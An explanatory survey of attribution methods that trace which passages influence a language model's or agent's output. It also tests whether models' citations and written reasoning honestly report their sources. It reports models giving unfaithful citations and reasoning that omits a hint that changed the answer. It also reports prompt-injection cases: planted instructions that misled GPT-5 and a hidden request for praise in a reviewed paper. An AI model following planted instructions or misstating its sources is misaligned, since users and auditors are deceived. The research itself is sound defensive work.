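rollout = Mₗ × … × M₂ × M₁, where each M = ½A + ½I

A is the table of one layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and l is the number of layers. I is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of each vector that a layer passes on unchanged.

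Suppose that in the first layer, the full stop takes 0.8 of its attention from "three". In the second, the output position takes 0.6 from the full stop. The output never attends to "three" directly, but rollout gives the word a score of

(½ × 0.6) × (½ × 0.8) = 0.12

Averaging over heads can still hide such a chain. If only one of 32 heads in each layer carried the information, the score would fall to about 0.0001. An influential passage could therefore get a near-zero rollout score, which means only that no strong chain appears in the averages.

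Rollout also leaves out the vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) explains that the "influence" rollout measures is this simplified flow, which can differ from what happens to the model's actual vectors. *AtMan* (2023) adds that rollout disregards the probabilities of the possible outputs. Rollout would therefore give the lease the same scores whether the tester asked about "three" or "two". On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23%, compared with 74% for the AtMan method, which changes the attention on parts of the input and measures the effect. Rollout was at a disadvantage there because its inventors designed it for models that classify text.

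The number of attention weights required grows quickly with document length. For a 60,000-token lease, averaged attention uses 60,000 weights from each head to score one output word. Rollout uses the weights between all pairs of tokens, about 1.8 billion per head.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score of an answer would change if a token's vector changed slightly. The simplest gradient method multiplies it by the vector itself:

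gradient × input for token i = sum over k of xᵢₖ × ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

Here f is the answer's score before softmax and xᵢₖ is the k-th number in the token's starting vector. The method needs one ordinary run and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients and takes considerably more time and memory.

The supply contract with two copies of its payment term shows how a gradient can miss influence. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose that

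f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

If two sentences state the same fact, the model's answer can be represented as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. This equals 1 if either sentence is present. The gradient is 1 − x₂ for the first sentence and 1 − x₁ for the second, so when both are present, both score zero, as they nearly did under leave-one-out. A near-zero score means that a small change to the token would barely affect the answer, but removing it along with its duplicate might.

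Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline x′, such as padding tokens, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

When both sentences are a fraction α of the way from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 − α. Its average over the path is 0.5, so each sentence scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1, which is the total change in f. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives this equality as a general property of the method. Software can only approximate the average by sampling points on the path, and each point needs another run and backward pass. With ten equally spaced points ending at the real input, each sentence would score 0.45 instead of 0.5.

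A near-zero integrated gradient means the token contributed little compared with the baseline, or its positive and negative effects cancelled out. A different baseline can give a different score.

Some methods combine gradients with attention. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose Grad-ELLM, which calculates for each token in each layer

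score = max(0, attention-based weight × sum over k of gₖvₖ)

Here vₖ is the k-th number in the vector that the token supplies to attention, and gₖ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the k-th number in the attention output. If the sum is negative, the token made the answer less likely, but the formula gives zero. The contract's mention of an earlier 45-day agreement could therefore look unused even if it lowered the probability of "30 days".

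### AT2 and AttnTrace

Plain averaging trusts every attention head equally. AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses deletion experiments to learn which heads deserve more trust:

1. Collect 2,000 example prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each example, delete random parts of the input 32 times and record how the probability of the response changes.
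3. Give every head h a coefficient θₕ, and adjust the coefficients until the scores predict the recorded changes as well as possible.
4. Score passages in new documents with the same coefficients:

   AT2 score = sum over all heads of θₕ × attention from head h to the passage

In the two-head example, training might give the first head a coefficient of 0.9 and the second 0.05. "Three" then scores 0.54 and the full stop about 0.13, which reverses the order that averaging produced.

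Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half as long as one ordinary run, even when the software has to recalculate attention weights it didn't store. AT2 therefore suits an organisation that checks thousands of answers from one model, but not someone checking a single disputed contract.

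On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that ran many deletions on every answer, even though averaged attention predicted them poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested questions that each needed two passages, keeping only the highest-scoring passages. The models' answers improved, so a low score was a reasonable sign that a passage wasn't needed for that question. A near-zero score is still only a prediction that deletion would have little effect, and it assumes that the effects of separate passages add up.

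AttnTrace keeps all heads equal and changes how it averages. It uses only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, so the many uninformative tokens can't dilute the score. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages. If B is the number of selections, the formula is

AttnTrace score = (1/B) × sum, over the selections that include the passage, of the average A(i) for its top five tokens

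The random selections help with duplicates. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so if five identical instructions share its attention equally, none can receive more than 0.2. A selection of 40% contains two of the five on average, and each could then receive up to 0.5.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the planted instructions and false passages described earlier, again using Llama 3.1 8B. Each percentage is the share of selected passages that contained planted text.

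| Method | Planted instructions | False passages | Seconds per document with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5–8% | 11–33% | 7–11 |
| Averaged attention | 72–81% | 75–87% | 2–3 |
| AT2 | 86–95% | 60–66% | 2.5–4 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 89–96% | 19–44 |

AttnTrace matched or beat TracLLM on every dataset and took a fraction of the time. AT2 did better than plain averaging on planted instructions but worse on false passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful heads may differ between tasks. If so, AT2's coefficients don't always transfer as well as its own experiments indicated.

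The researchers also tried AttnTrace on commercial models, using Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in. AttnTrace found 88% to 92% of the passages with planted instructions that had misled GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 3.5. Deleting the five passages it ranked highest cut the share of GPT-5's answers that followed the attacker from 60% to 0%. In another test, GPT-4o mini reviewed an 18,350-word paper containing a hidden request for praise. AttnTrace ranked the segment with that request first, and took 36 seconds.

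These cases suit a stand-in model because a direct command is likely to affect most models in a similar way. A stand-in is less suited to testing a payment clause, because it may rely on the clause for a fact that the commercial model already knows, as with AttriBoT's smaller models.

### DePass

DePass, from Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), divides every vector in the model into parts, one for each input token, and tracks the parts through all the layers. At every stage they sum to the original vector:

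vector at position i = part from token 1 + part from token 2 + … + part from token n

At the start, each position contains only its own token's part. Attention then moves parts between positions using the weights from the original run. The feed-forward network is harder to divide because its output isn't a sum of the separate effects of its inputs. DePass calculates how strongly each part matches each unit in the network, then uses softmax to divide the unit's output among the parts.

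At the last layer, the method converts each part into a share of the answer's score. In one example, a model completes a sentence about an artist who lives in Berlin, the capital of a country the model has to name. "Capital" adds 5.27 to the score of "Germany", "Berlin" adds 3.48 and "artist" adds 1.14.

On two sets of short prompts, deleting the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than deleting those chosen by gradients, averaged attention or rollout. When the researchers kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally well.

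A near-zero share means the token's content added little to the answer's score when the attention weights are held fixed. But a passage can still matter by directing attention elsewhere. The heading "Notice period" may help a model find the clause below it without contributing to the word "three". Deleting the heading could then change the answer even if its share was zero. Huang and Chan recommend testing attribution scores both with attention held fixed and with attention recalculated after each change. Testing both ways would reveal such cases.

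DePass needs only one modified run, but giving each of 60,000 tokens its own part would mean storing 60,000 parts at every position. The formula also allows one part per clause, which would reduce the storage needed for a long lease but would lose detail within each clause.

### Attribution graphs over learned features

An attribution graph adds the intermediate steps between a passage and an answer. Researchers first train a separate network to describe the model's vectors as combinations of features, which are recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number of months". The graph links tokens to features, features to other features, and features to the output. A typical link has the weight

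link from s to t = activation of s × effect of one unit of s on t

If the notice clause activates a "number of months" feature at 2.0, and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the score of "three", the link from the feature to "three" has a weight of 3.0. A graph of such links could help explain a misreading, because it might show that the clause activated a "number of weeks" feature instead.

The software usually removes weak links to keep the graph readable. A missing link may therefore mean that the effect is small, or that the learned features don't describe part of a vector. The method needs full access to the model and a trained set of features, and Hong and colleagues describe building and pruning such graphs as resource-intensive and hard to scale.

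DePass can trace one feature back to the text with less computation. The feature's activation is a sum of contributions from the input tokens, so the largest contributions identify the words that activated it. In one test, models received false information along with a factual prompt, and the tokens that contributed most to a pattern associated with untruthful statements were then masked. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 61% with no added information, 3% with the false information and 59% after masking. An earlier masking method reached 16%. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

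### Whether attention explains outputs

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of feature importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. If two incompatible sets of weights fit the same output equally well, it is hard to see why either should count as the explanation.

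*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. The alternative weights did poorly on a diagnostic test that Wiegreffe and Pinter designed, so their existence didn't prove that the original weights were useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that finding out which input tokens mattered calls for methods designed for that purpose. This was reasonable, but gradients, one of the main alternatives, have since done much worse than attention on the long documents that Wang and colleagues tested.

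According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), the early studies mostly used models that classify text. Current models generate text, and researchers can now check attention scores against the effects of deletion. The evidence partly supports both sides. Raw attention weights are unreliable, as Jain and Wallace argued, but AT2's results show that attention can predict the effects of deletion well when a method learns which heads to use.

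Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a network called ExpNet to convert attention weights into highlights, using human judgements of which words were important instead of deletion results. ExpNet agreed with human annotators better than 13 other methods on three classification tasks. Its training makes it a poor tool for finding ignored content, because it might highlight a clause that any person would consider important even if the model neglected it.

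Comparisons between methods can also be unfair. One common test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method whose scores average 0.9 keeps three times as many words as one averaging 0.3. The first method may look better only because the model received more of the text. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. After this correction, no method was consistently best at identifying words enough to produce the original output.

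### Highlighting the source of an answer

A reader checking an agent's work needs to know whether highlights reveal where an answer came from. To test this, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built cases where they knew the source. They first asked a model a question without any document, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. Then they added a passage that contradicted the model's answer, such as one placing the club in Ankara. If the model now answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage. In other cases, two passages gave different false answers, such as Ankara and Calgary, so the answer showed which passage the model had used.

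They tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters and four highlighting methods. Token deletion replaced one token at a time with padding. The others were integrated gradients, the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer, and MechLight, a new method that searches all layers for a head that favoured the model's answer over a rival:

preference = head's contribution to the score of the answer − its contribution to the score of the rival

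A head that adds 2.0 to "Ankara" and 0.5 to "Newport" has a preference of 1.5. MechLight picks the head with the highest preference and highlights the tokens it attended to.

The table shows how much the five highest scores reduced uncertainty about the answer's source. A reduction of 100% would mean knowing the source for certain. The last two columns show how high the answer itself ranked among the highlighted tokens, where 1 means first place, 0.5 means second and 0.1 means tenth.

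| Method | Document or memory | Which of two documents | Answer's rank, one document | Answer's rank, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Token deletion | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | Highly variable |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | Lower than token deletion | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Last-layer attention | About 9% | Lower than token deletion | 0.147 | 0.162 |

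Even the best method removed only a quarter of the uncertainty about which document the model had used. Integrated gradients often ranked the answer near the top but did little to show whether the model had taken it from the document or from memory. So if the method highlights "Ankara" in a passage, that is only weak evidence that the model got "Ankara" from the passage.

MechLight did best overall, but it used more information than the other methods because it needs to be given the rival answer. The researchers knew that answer because they had built each case. A person checking an ordinary summary often wouldn't know what the model might have written instead.

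All four methods did worse on longer texts, and the longest in the study averaged only two or three pages. On these, token deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the second of two documents, while last-layer attention and MechLight favoured the first. The bias remained when the researchers swapped the documents. A tester can check for it by running each comparison with the documents in both orders and distrusting any result that depends on their order.

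Sun and colleagues also examined 200 cases in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was not among the top five highlights. In about a third of the failures with short passages, the highlights fell on punctuation or common words such as "The". In longer passages, the highlights often fell on names and descriptions close to the answer, while others fell on words in the question.

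A standard deletion test wouldn't have exposed these problems. The test removes the tokens a method ranks highest and measures how far the answer's probability falls. With one contradictory passage, removing last-layer attention's choices lowered the probability more than removing any other method's choices on Qwen2.5 7B, even though last-layer attention did a poor job of identifying sources. On Pythia 6.9B, removing its choices lowered the probability the least. Because the ranking of methods can change between models, it's risky to rely on a published comparison without repeating it on the model in use.

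Sun and colleagues used only documents that contradicted what the model knew, so that they could be sure of the source of its answers. When the document and the model's memory agree, the source is uncertain, so highlights can't be scored in the same way. Most clauses in a real contract are closer to this second case.

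## Tracing influence through an agent's earlier steps

An agent drafting the tenant's letter may open page 31 of the lease, write "The notice period is three months" in its notes at the next step, and write the letter from those notes several steps later. By then, the context holds both the page and the note. The methods described so far score an output against its whole context in one pass, which *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls flat attribution.

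Suppose that direct influence runs from 0 to 1. Page 31 has an influence of 0.02 on the letter and 0.8 on the note, and the note has an influence of 0.9 on the letter. A flat method reports 0.02 for page 31, so the agent seems to have ignored the clause. But the page also influenced the letter through the note:

0.02 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

Tang and colleagues call this failure of flat attribution "provenance collapse". A source gets a low score because the model has already incorporated the source's content into its own text. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem within a single long answer, where the model's intermediate reasoning receives credit that should go to the original input.

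Deletion tests have this problem too. The note acts as a second copy of the clause, like the repeated payment term in the supply contract, so removing page 31 alone barely lowers the probability of the letter. If compaction has removed the page from the context, a flat method can't score it.

### CAGE: adding up every path

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced a method called CAGE that follows influence through the model's own text:

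1. For each sentence the model generated, score the influence of every earlier sentence, whether it came from the prompt or from the model. Any method that scores single predictions can supply these numbers.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each generated sentence's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Treat the scores as links in a graph. Multiply the scores along each path from a prompt sentence to the answer, then add up the paths.

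For the letter, the table of scores might be:

| Generated text | Page 31 | Tenant's request | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Letter | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Page 31 gets 0.74, as before, and the request gets 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The two add up to 1, so CAGE has traced all of the note's influence back to the original inputs.

For longer outputs, the software adds up the paths with matrix algebra. If A is the table of direct influence, the total influence is

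A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers paths with two links, A³ covers paths with three, and so on. The sum is finite because links only run forwards through the text.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that removes one unit of text at a time and records the change in the log-probability of every later unit. Because each run tests one unit against all later ones, a transcript with 100 units needs only about 100 runs to cover its 4,950 pairs.

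Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five scoring methods. The tasks were listing facts from a prompt, solving school maths problems and answering questions that required several steps. When they deleted the highest-scoring sentences first, CAGE did better than the flat version of the same scoring method in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other tasks. The gains varied a lot. On a measure where lower is better, one score fell from 0.305 to 0.230 and another only from 0.185 to 0.184.

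The paper's headline average gain of 40% comes from a different test, which checked whether every sentence needed for a maths problem received a roughly equal share of the credit. When CAGE used deletion scores on Qwen 3 8B, the proportion of needed sentences that passed rose from 23% to 43%, so most still failed. The test also assumes the model relies on these sentences about equally, which may not be true.

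Like Grad-ELLM, CAGE can't show that a passage made the answer less likely, because it sets negative scores to zero. But when Walker and Ewetz kept negative scores and skipped the division by totals, signs flipped along the paths and some values grew so large that they hid the important sentences.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs differently. It runs the model on the same fixed response twice, once with the original context and once with the passages masked, and divides the change in log-probability among the masked tokens. Positive scores mark support and negative scores mark opposition. If the response includes the agent's note, the lease clause gets credit for its effect on both the note and the letter, but the score for the whole response doesn't show which part the clause affected. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks in one standard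 deletion test.

Adding up paths can also attribute influence to text that had none. Suppose the agent's note records both the notice period and the landlord's address, and a tester asks where the address in the letter came from. The note strongly influenced the address and the notice clause strongly influenced the note, so the notice clause gets a high score even though it doesn't contain the address. Smaller units would reduce this error but make the table larger.

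### Tokengeist: searching backwards through a conversation

CAGE gives each source a score, while Tokengeist maps the route from a claim back to its sources. Tang and colleagues illustrate the need for such a map with an airline's support agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent had worked out the customer's eligibility four turns earlier, from a health reason the customer gave and an insurance field in a booking record. It had found the record through a chain of lookups that began with the customer's user ID. Flat attribution gave its highest score to a cancellation confirmation that didn't mention insurance.

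Tokengeist starts from the words in question and works backwards:

1. It scores every sentence in the earlier turns with an existing attribution method. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. It selects the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If a selected turn came from the user or the system instructions, that branch of the search ends.
4. If the turn is a tool result, the search moves to the assistant turn that made the tool call. This link is automatic because outside software, and not the model, produced the result.
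5. If the turn came from the assistant, its full text becomes the new target, and the scoring starts again on everything before it.

The search goes back at most eight links. Tokengeist then prunes the graph by keeping only the links from each turn that score at least 0.85 times the strongest link's score. If a turn's links to three earlier turns score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04, the threshold is 0.085, so Tokengeist keeps only the first two. A relative threshold is useful because typical attention scores are small and vary between parts of a conversation.

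Pruning makes the map readable, but it can remove a source that influenced the answer through many weak links. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about images. An officer's cap, an important part of the picture, ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest path, and second when the researchers added up all the paths. A turn's absence from a Tokengeist map is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored it.

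The fifth step has the same weakness that CAGE has with the landlord's address. Once the search reaches the agent's note, it looks for the sources of the whole note, including parts unrelated to the original question.

### Results on 685 conversations

Tang and colleagues built the MTCABench benchmark from two existing collections of conversations with tool-using agents, ConFETTI and TauBench. It contains 3,970 claims or other spans of text from 685 conversations, each with a reference graph of its sources. The longest path in these graphs has 17 links. They chose settings on some of the conversations and tested on the rest, using four open models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

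With averaged attention as the scoring method, flat attribution found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and collection, while Tokengeist found between 82% and 94%. The table shows averages over the four models for TauBench, which has the longer conversations. Link accuracy is an F1 score, so both missing and wrong links lower it.

| Scoring method | Sources found, flat | Sources found, Tokengeist | Link accuracy, flat | Link accuracy, Tokengeist |
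|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 15% | 87% | 19% | 53% |
| AT2 | 20% | 86% | 18% | 55% |
| ContextCite | 24% | 78% | 17% | 49% |
| AttnTrace | 28% | 65% | 12% | 21% |
| Text similarity | 40% | 77% | 10% | 15% |

AttnTrace, which did very well at finding planted instructions, did poorly here. Tokengeist improved its results, but a backward search repeats the scoring method's errors at every step.

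Distance alone doesn't explain why flat attribution missed so much. Among TauBench sources at least ten turns before the claim, flat attention found 18.6% of those one link away and 0.4% of those four or more links away. Tokengeist found more than 90% of each group. Automatically linking tool results to tool calls accounts for about a third of the improvement in link accuracy on TauBench, but almost none of the increase in sources found.

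Part of the rise in sources found comes from returning more turns. The flat version can select at most three, while Tokengeist's search collected about 18 per claim on TauBench, where conversations average 27 turns. But F1 penalises wrong turns, and with averaged attention, F1 for identifying the right turns still rose from 22% to 68%, so returning more turns can't explain the whole gain.

Even the 82–94% figure can mislead someone checking whether an agent used a document. The benchmark counts a source as original only if the trail ends there. When an agent opens a lease with a file reader, the lease enters the conversation as a tool result, and the trail continues to whatever led the agent to open that file. The figure therefore mostly measures whether the trace reached the user's request. The F1 score for turns is a better guide to whether the trace passed through the right document. The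 TauBench conversations average only about 7,000 tokens, so the results don't show how well the search works when one tool result is a forty-page lease.

### Reference answers written by models

Language models drafted all of the benchmark's reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the spans, and then four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, independently traced each span's sources. The models had to support every link with an exact quotation from the earlier turn.

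An automatic check by Tang and colleagues found defects in 18.9% of GPT-5.4's graphs, such as quotations that didn't appear in the cited turn. Three of the researchers also reviewed 100 of those graphs and accepted 95 as correct or having only minor problems. All three initially gave the same verdict on 64 of the 100, and the paper reports near-perfect agreement only after they had resolved their differences.

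The other three models then worked from improved instructions, and their choices of turns agreed closely, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93. A majority vote selected most of the final graphs. One researcher judged 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had produced which graph. The final graphs all pass the automatic check, but it can't detect links that are well formed but wrong.

This is more careful than accepting one model's labels, but the 100 graphs that people reviewed came from the first round, and the researchers don't report a similar review of the final set. Agreement between models from one company is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the models may make the same mistakes.

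The labels are probably most reliable for copied details such as booking numbers, which anyone can follow through the text. They are less trustworthy where the agent exercised judgement. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can tell which steps in a written chain of reasoning changed the outcome. They measured each step's effect by restarting the original model from that step 50 times and recording how often it reached the same answer. In one solution, two similar sentences raised the possibility of an error, but only the second had an effect, increasing the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable models judging the steps did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

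### Using another model as a stand-in

GPT-4.1 produced the agent's side of the TauBench conversations, but the researchers calculated attention scores using small open models. The scores therefore describe the open models, not GPT-4.1.

To test whether this matters, Tang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B rewrite the assistant turns, while keeping the recorded user messages and tool results. Each model then traced its own text. Tokengeist still did better than flat attribution. On the TauBench conversations, it raised link accuracy with averaged attention from 32% to 59% for Llama and from 35% to 65% for Qwen.

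The replay shows that the backward search also helps when a model traces its own output, but it can't show that Llama's attention matches GPT-4.1's. The small models reproduced only about half of the tool calls, and the researchers kept only claims whose whole route was reproduced. Those routes were shorter than average, so the test also favoured easier cases.

An organisation that runs an open model can avoid the problem by having the model trace its own work, provided the organisation keeps the full prompt. For 36 turns written by Llama, attention weights calculated afterwards were almost identical to the originals. Without the system instructions, the three highest-ranked earlier turns stayed the same for fewer than one turn in ten.

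### Information that accounts for a claim and information that caused it

In a trace, as in a single answer, text can support a claim without having caused the agent to make it. If both the lease and the tenant's first message give the notice period as three months, the transcript alone can't show which one the agent relied on. Tang and colleagues state that their scores measure agreement with the annotation standard, not with the causes inside the model.

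Tokengeist found 77% of the original sources on TauBench when it used text similarity for scoring. Text similarity compares the meaning of sentences and uses nothing from inside the model that wrote them or the model doing the tracing, so a method can score well at finding sources without measuring influence. The low link accuracy of text similarity suggests that attention adds information about the intermediate steps, but the reference links used to judge that accuracy also come from reading the transcript.

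*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions. In tests of open models, some stand-ins identified the labelled sources better than the model that had acted. This suggests that the labels may not record what happened inside the acting model, although noise in the scoring method could also explain the result.

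Their work also shows that a single action can have several correct explanations. An agent that cancels a flight may have based the decision on the airline's policy and taken the booking number from the customer's message. By contrast, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* assigns each action one root cause and an ordered chain of contributing steps. Tracing one detail at a time is safer for a document audit, because a trace of the whole action could identify the customer's message and miss the policy.

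A trace that only accounts for a claim can still help find an error. In one MTCABench conversation, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway. The reference graph leads back to the first request, showing that the agent acted on an outdated instruction. For incorrect claims like this one, Tokengeist with averaged attention raised the F1 score for finding the source of the error from 16% to 66%. But it was no better than flat attribution at finding the correction that the agent should have followed, with scores of 28% and 30%. A trace shows what the agent may have acted on, so a reviewer still has to check the rest of the conversation to find the instruction the agent neglected.

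To test whether page 31 caused the wording of the letter, a tester can return the agent to the moment before it opened the page, change "three months" to "four months" and let the agent continue. The agent then writes a new note as well as a new letter, so the test includes influence that passed through the note. Wei and colleagues distinguish this kind of test, which measures effects across many possible continuations, from their own deletions within one fixed transcript. Rerunning the agent takes much more computation, because the tester has to repeat its work many times, with and without the change. The tester can reduce the computation by using Tokengeist to help choose which earlier steps to change first.

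## What models report about the passages they used

Asking an agent which passages it used takes much less compute than rerunning it many times. A model can attach citations to its answer, mention a passage in the reasoning it writes before answering, or reply to a direct question such as "Would your letter change without page 31?" It generates these reports in the same way as the letter, so they can misstate which passages affected the letter, just as the letter can misstate the lease.

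*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. Unsound explanations are the greater danger for someone looking for ignored content, because they make an ignored clause look used. Most experiments measure incompleteness, which is easier to test.

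### Citations that support a claim

Suppose the model writes "three months" because that period was common in its training data, then cites page 31, which happens to agree. The citation is correct because the page supports the claim, but unfaithful because the model didn't get the claim from the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching passages and having a model answer from them.) In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, and a reader who follows a citation can check only whether it is correct.

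Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer into a passage which that sentence didn't cite.
3. They run the model again and check whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

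When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen2.5-7B named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

Citations moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set of web questions. A similar test shows why the control matters. When the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of answers cited that passage, but all of them had cited it before the change.

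The planted words state part of the answer, so the model may have used them in the second run. The test therefore shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't directly show which passage produced the original answer. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points.

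van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values made the model start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?" The values at the answer word were not among the strongest influences, which suggests that the model may decide to cite separately from working out the answer. This was one small model answering short factual questions. If larger models use the same shortcut, it would work badly on a lease, where dozens of clauses mention the tenant.

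### Training citations against deletion tests

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model to cite the text that influenced it, using deletion scores as the standard of truth. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, they calculate

drop = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

reward = drop + hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

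The drop is the leave-one-out score for all the cited sentences together. The hold is close to zero or positive if those sentences are enough by themselves. In the earlier example, deleting the notice clause lowered the probability of "three" from 0.90 to 0.03, a drop of 3.40. If the clause alone gives a probability of 0.85, the hold is −0.06 and the reward is 3.34.

If a schedule repeats the notice period, citing only the clause brings almost no reward, as with leave-one-out, but citing both copies restores it. The formula thus favours citing every copy, which is useful to an auditor. But if the model would have written "three months" even without the lease, every citation gets a reward near zero, so the method has little basis for choosing between them.

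SelfCite samples ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. To avoid repeating this work for every answer, the researchers then use 2,000 documents with questions to train the model on pairs of responses that differ only in their citations, so that it learns to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. The improved citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. The researchers prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs. Without that correction, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and citation quality on one dataset fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

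Across five datasets, training raised the average quality score from 73.8 to 77.9, and the score reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose among sampled citations. ContextCite scored 68.9 with 256 deletion runs per answer. The score is an F1 based on GPT-4o's judgement of whether the cited sentences support each statement. The improvement therefore shows that deletion rewards help a model find supporting text, but it is only indirect evidence that the model used the text it cited.

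### How finely to cite

A citation to a single sentence is quick to check, but the sentence may not support the claim by itself. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided documents into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, to cite blocks by number. In one example, a model answered correctly, but its citation was inadequate because it included the sentence that named Alberic III and not the sentences that described the relationship in question.

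Larger blocks contain more text, so the researchers compared only statements that cited similar numbers of sentences in total. Citations were usually best with blocks of four to eight sentences. The best block size raised citation quality by 2% to 97% compared with the smallest block size available, with a median of 40%. Answer correctness hardly changed.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because precision counts a block as relevant if any part of it is, and a large block is more likely to contain something relevant. Recall doesn't have this problem, since the judge considers all the cited text together. Like SelfCite's score, both measure whether the cited text supports the answer, not whether the model used it. For a lease, citing whole clauses seems a sensible compromise, though a citation can be correct even if the model ignored an exception in the clause's last sentence.

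### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced them, researchers place a hint in the input and look for cases where it changes the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked a model which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly chose Mississippian, but switched to Hohokam when the prompt said a Stanford professor preferred that answer. A second model then judged whether the reasoning attributed the switch to the professor.

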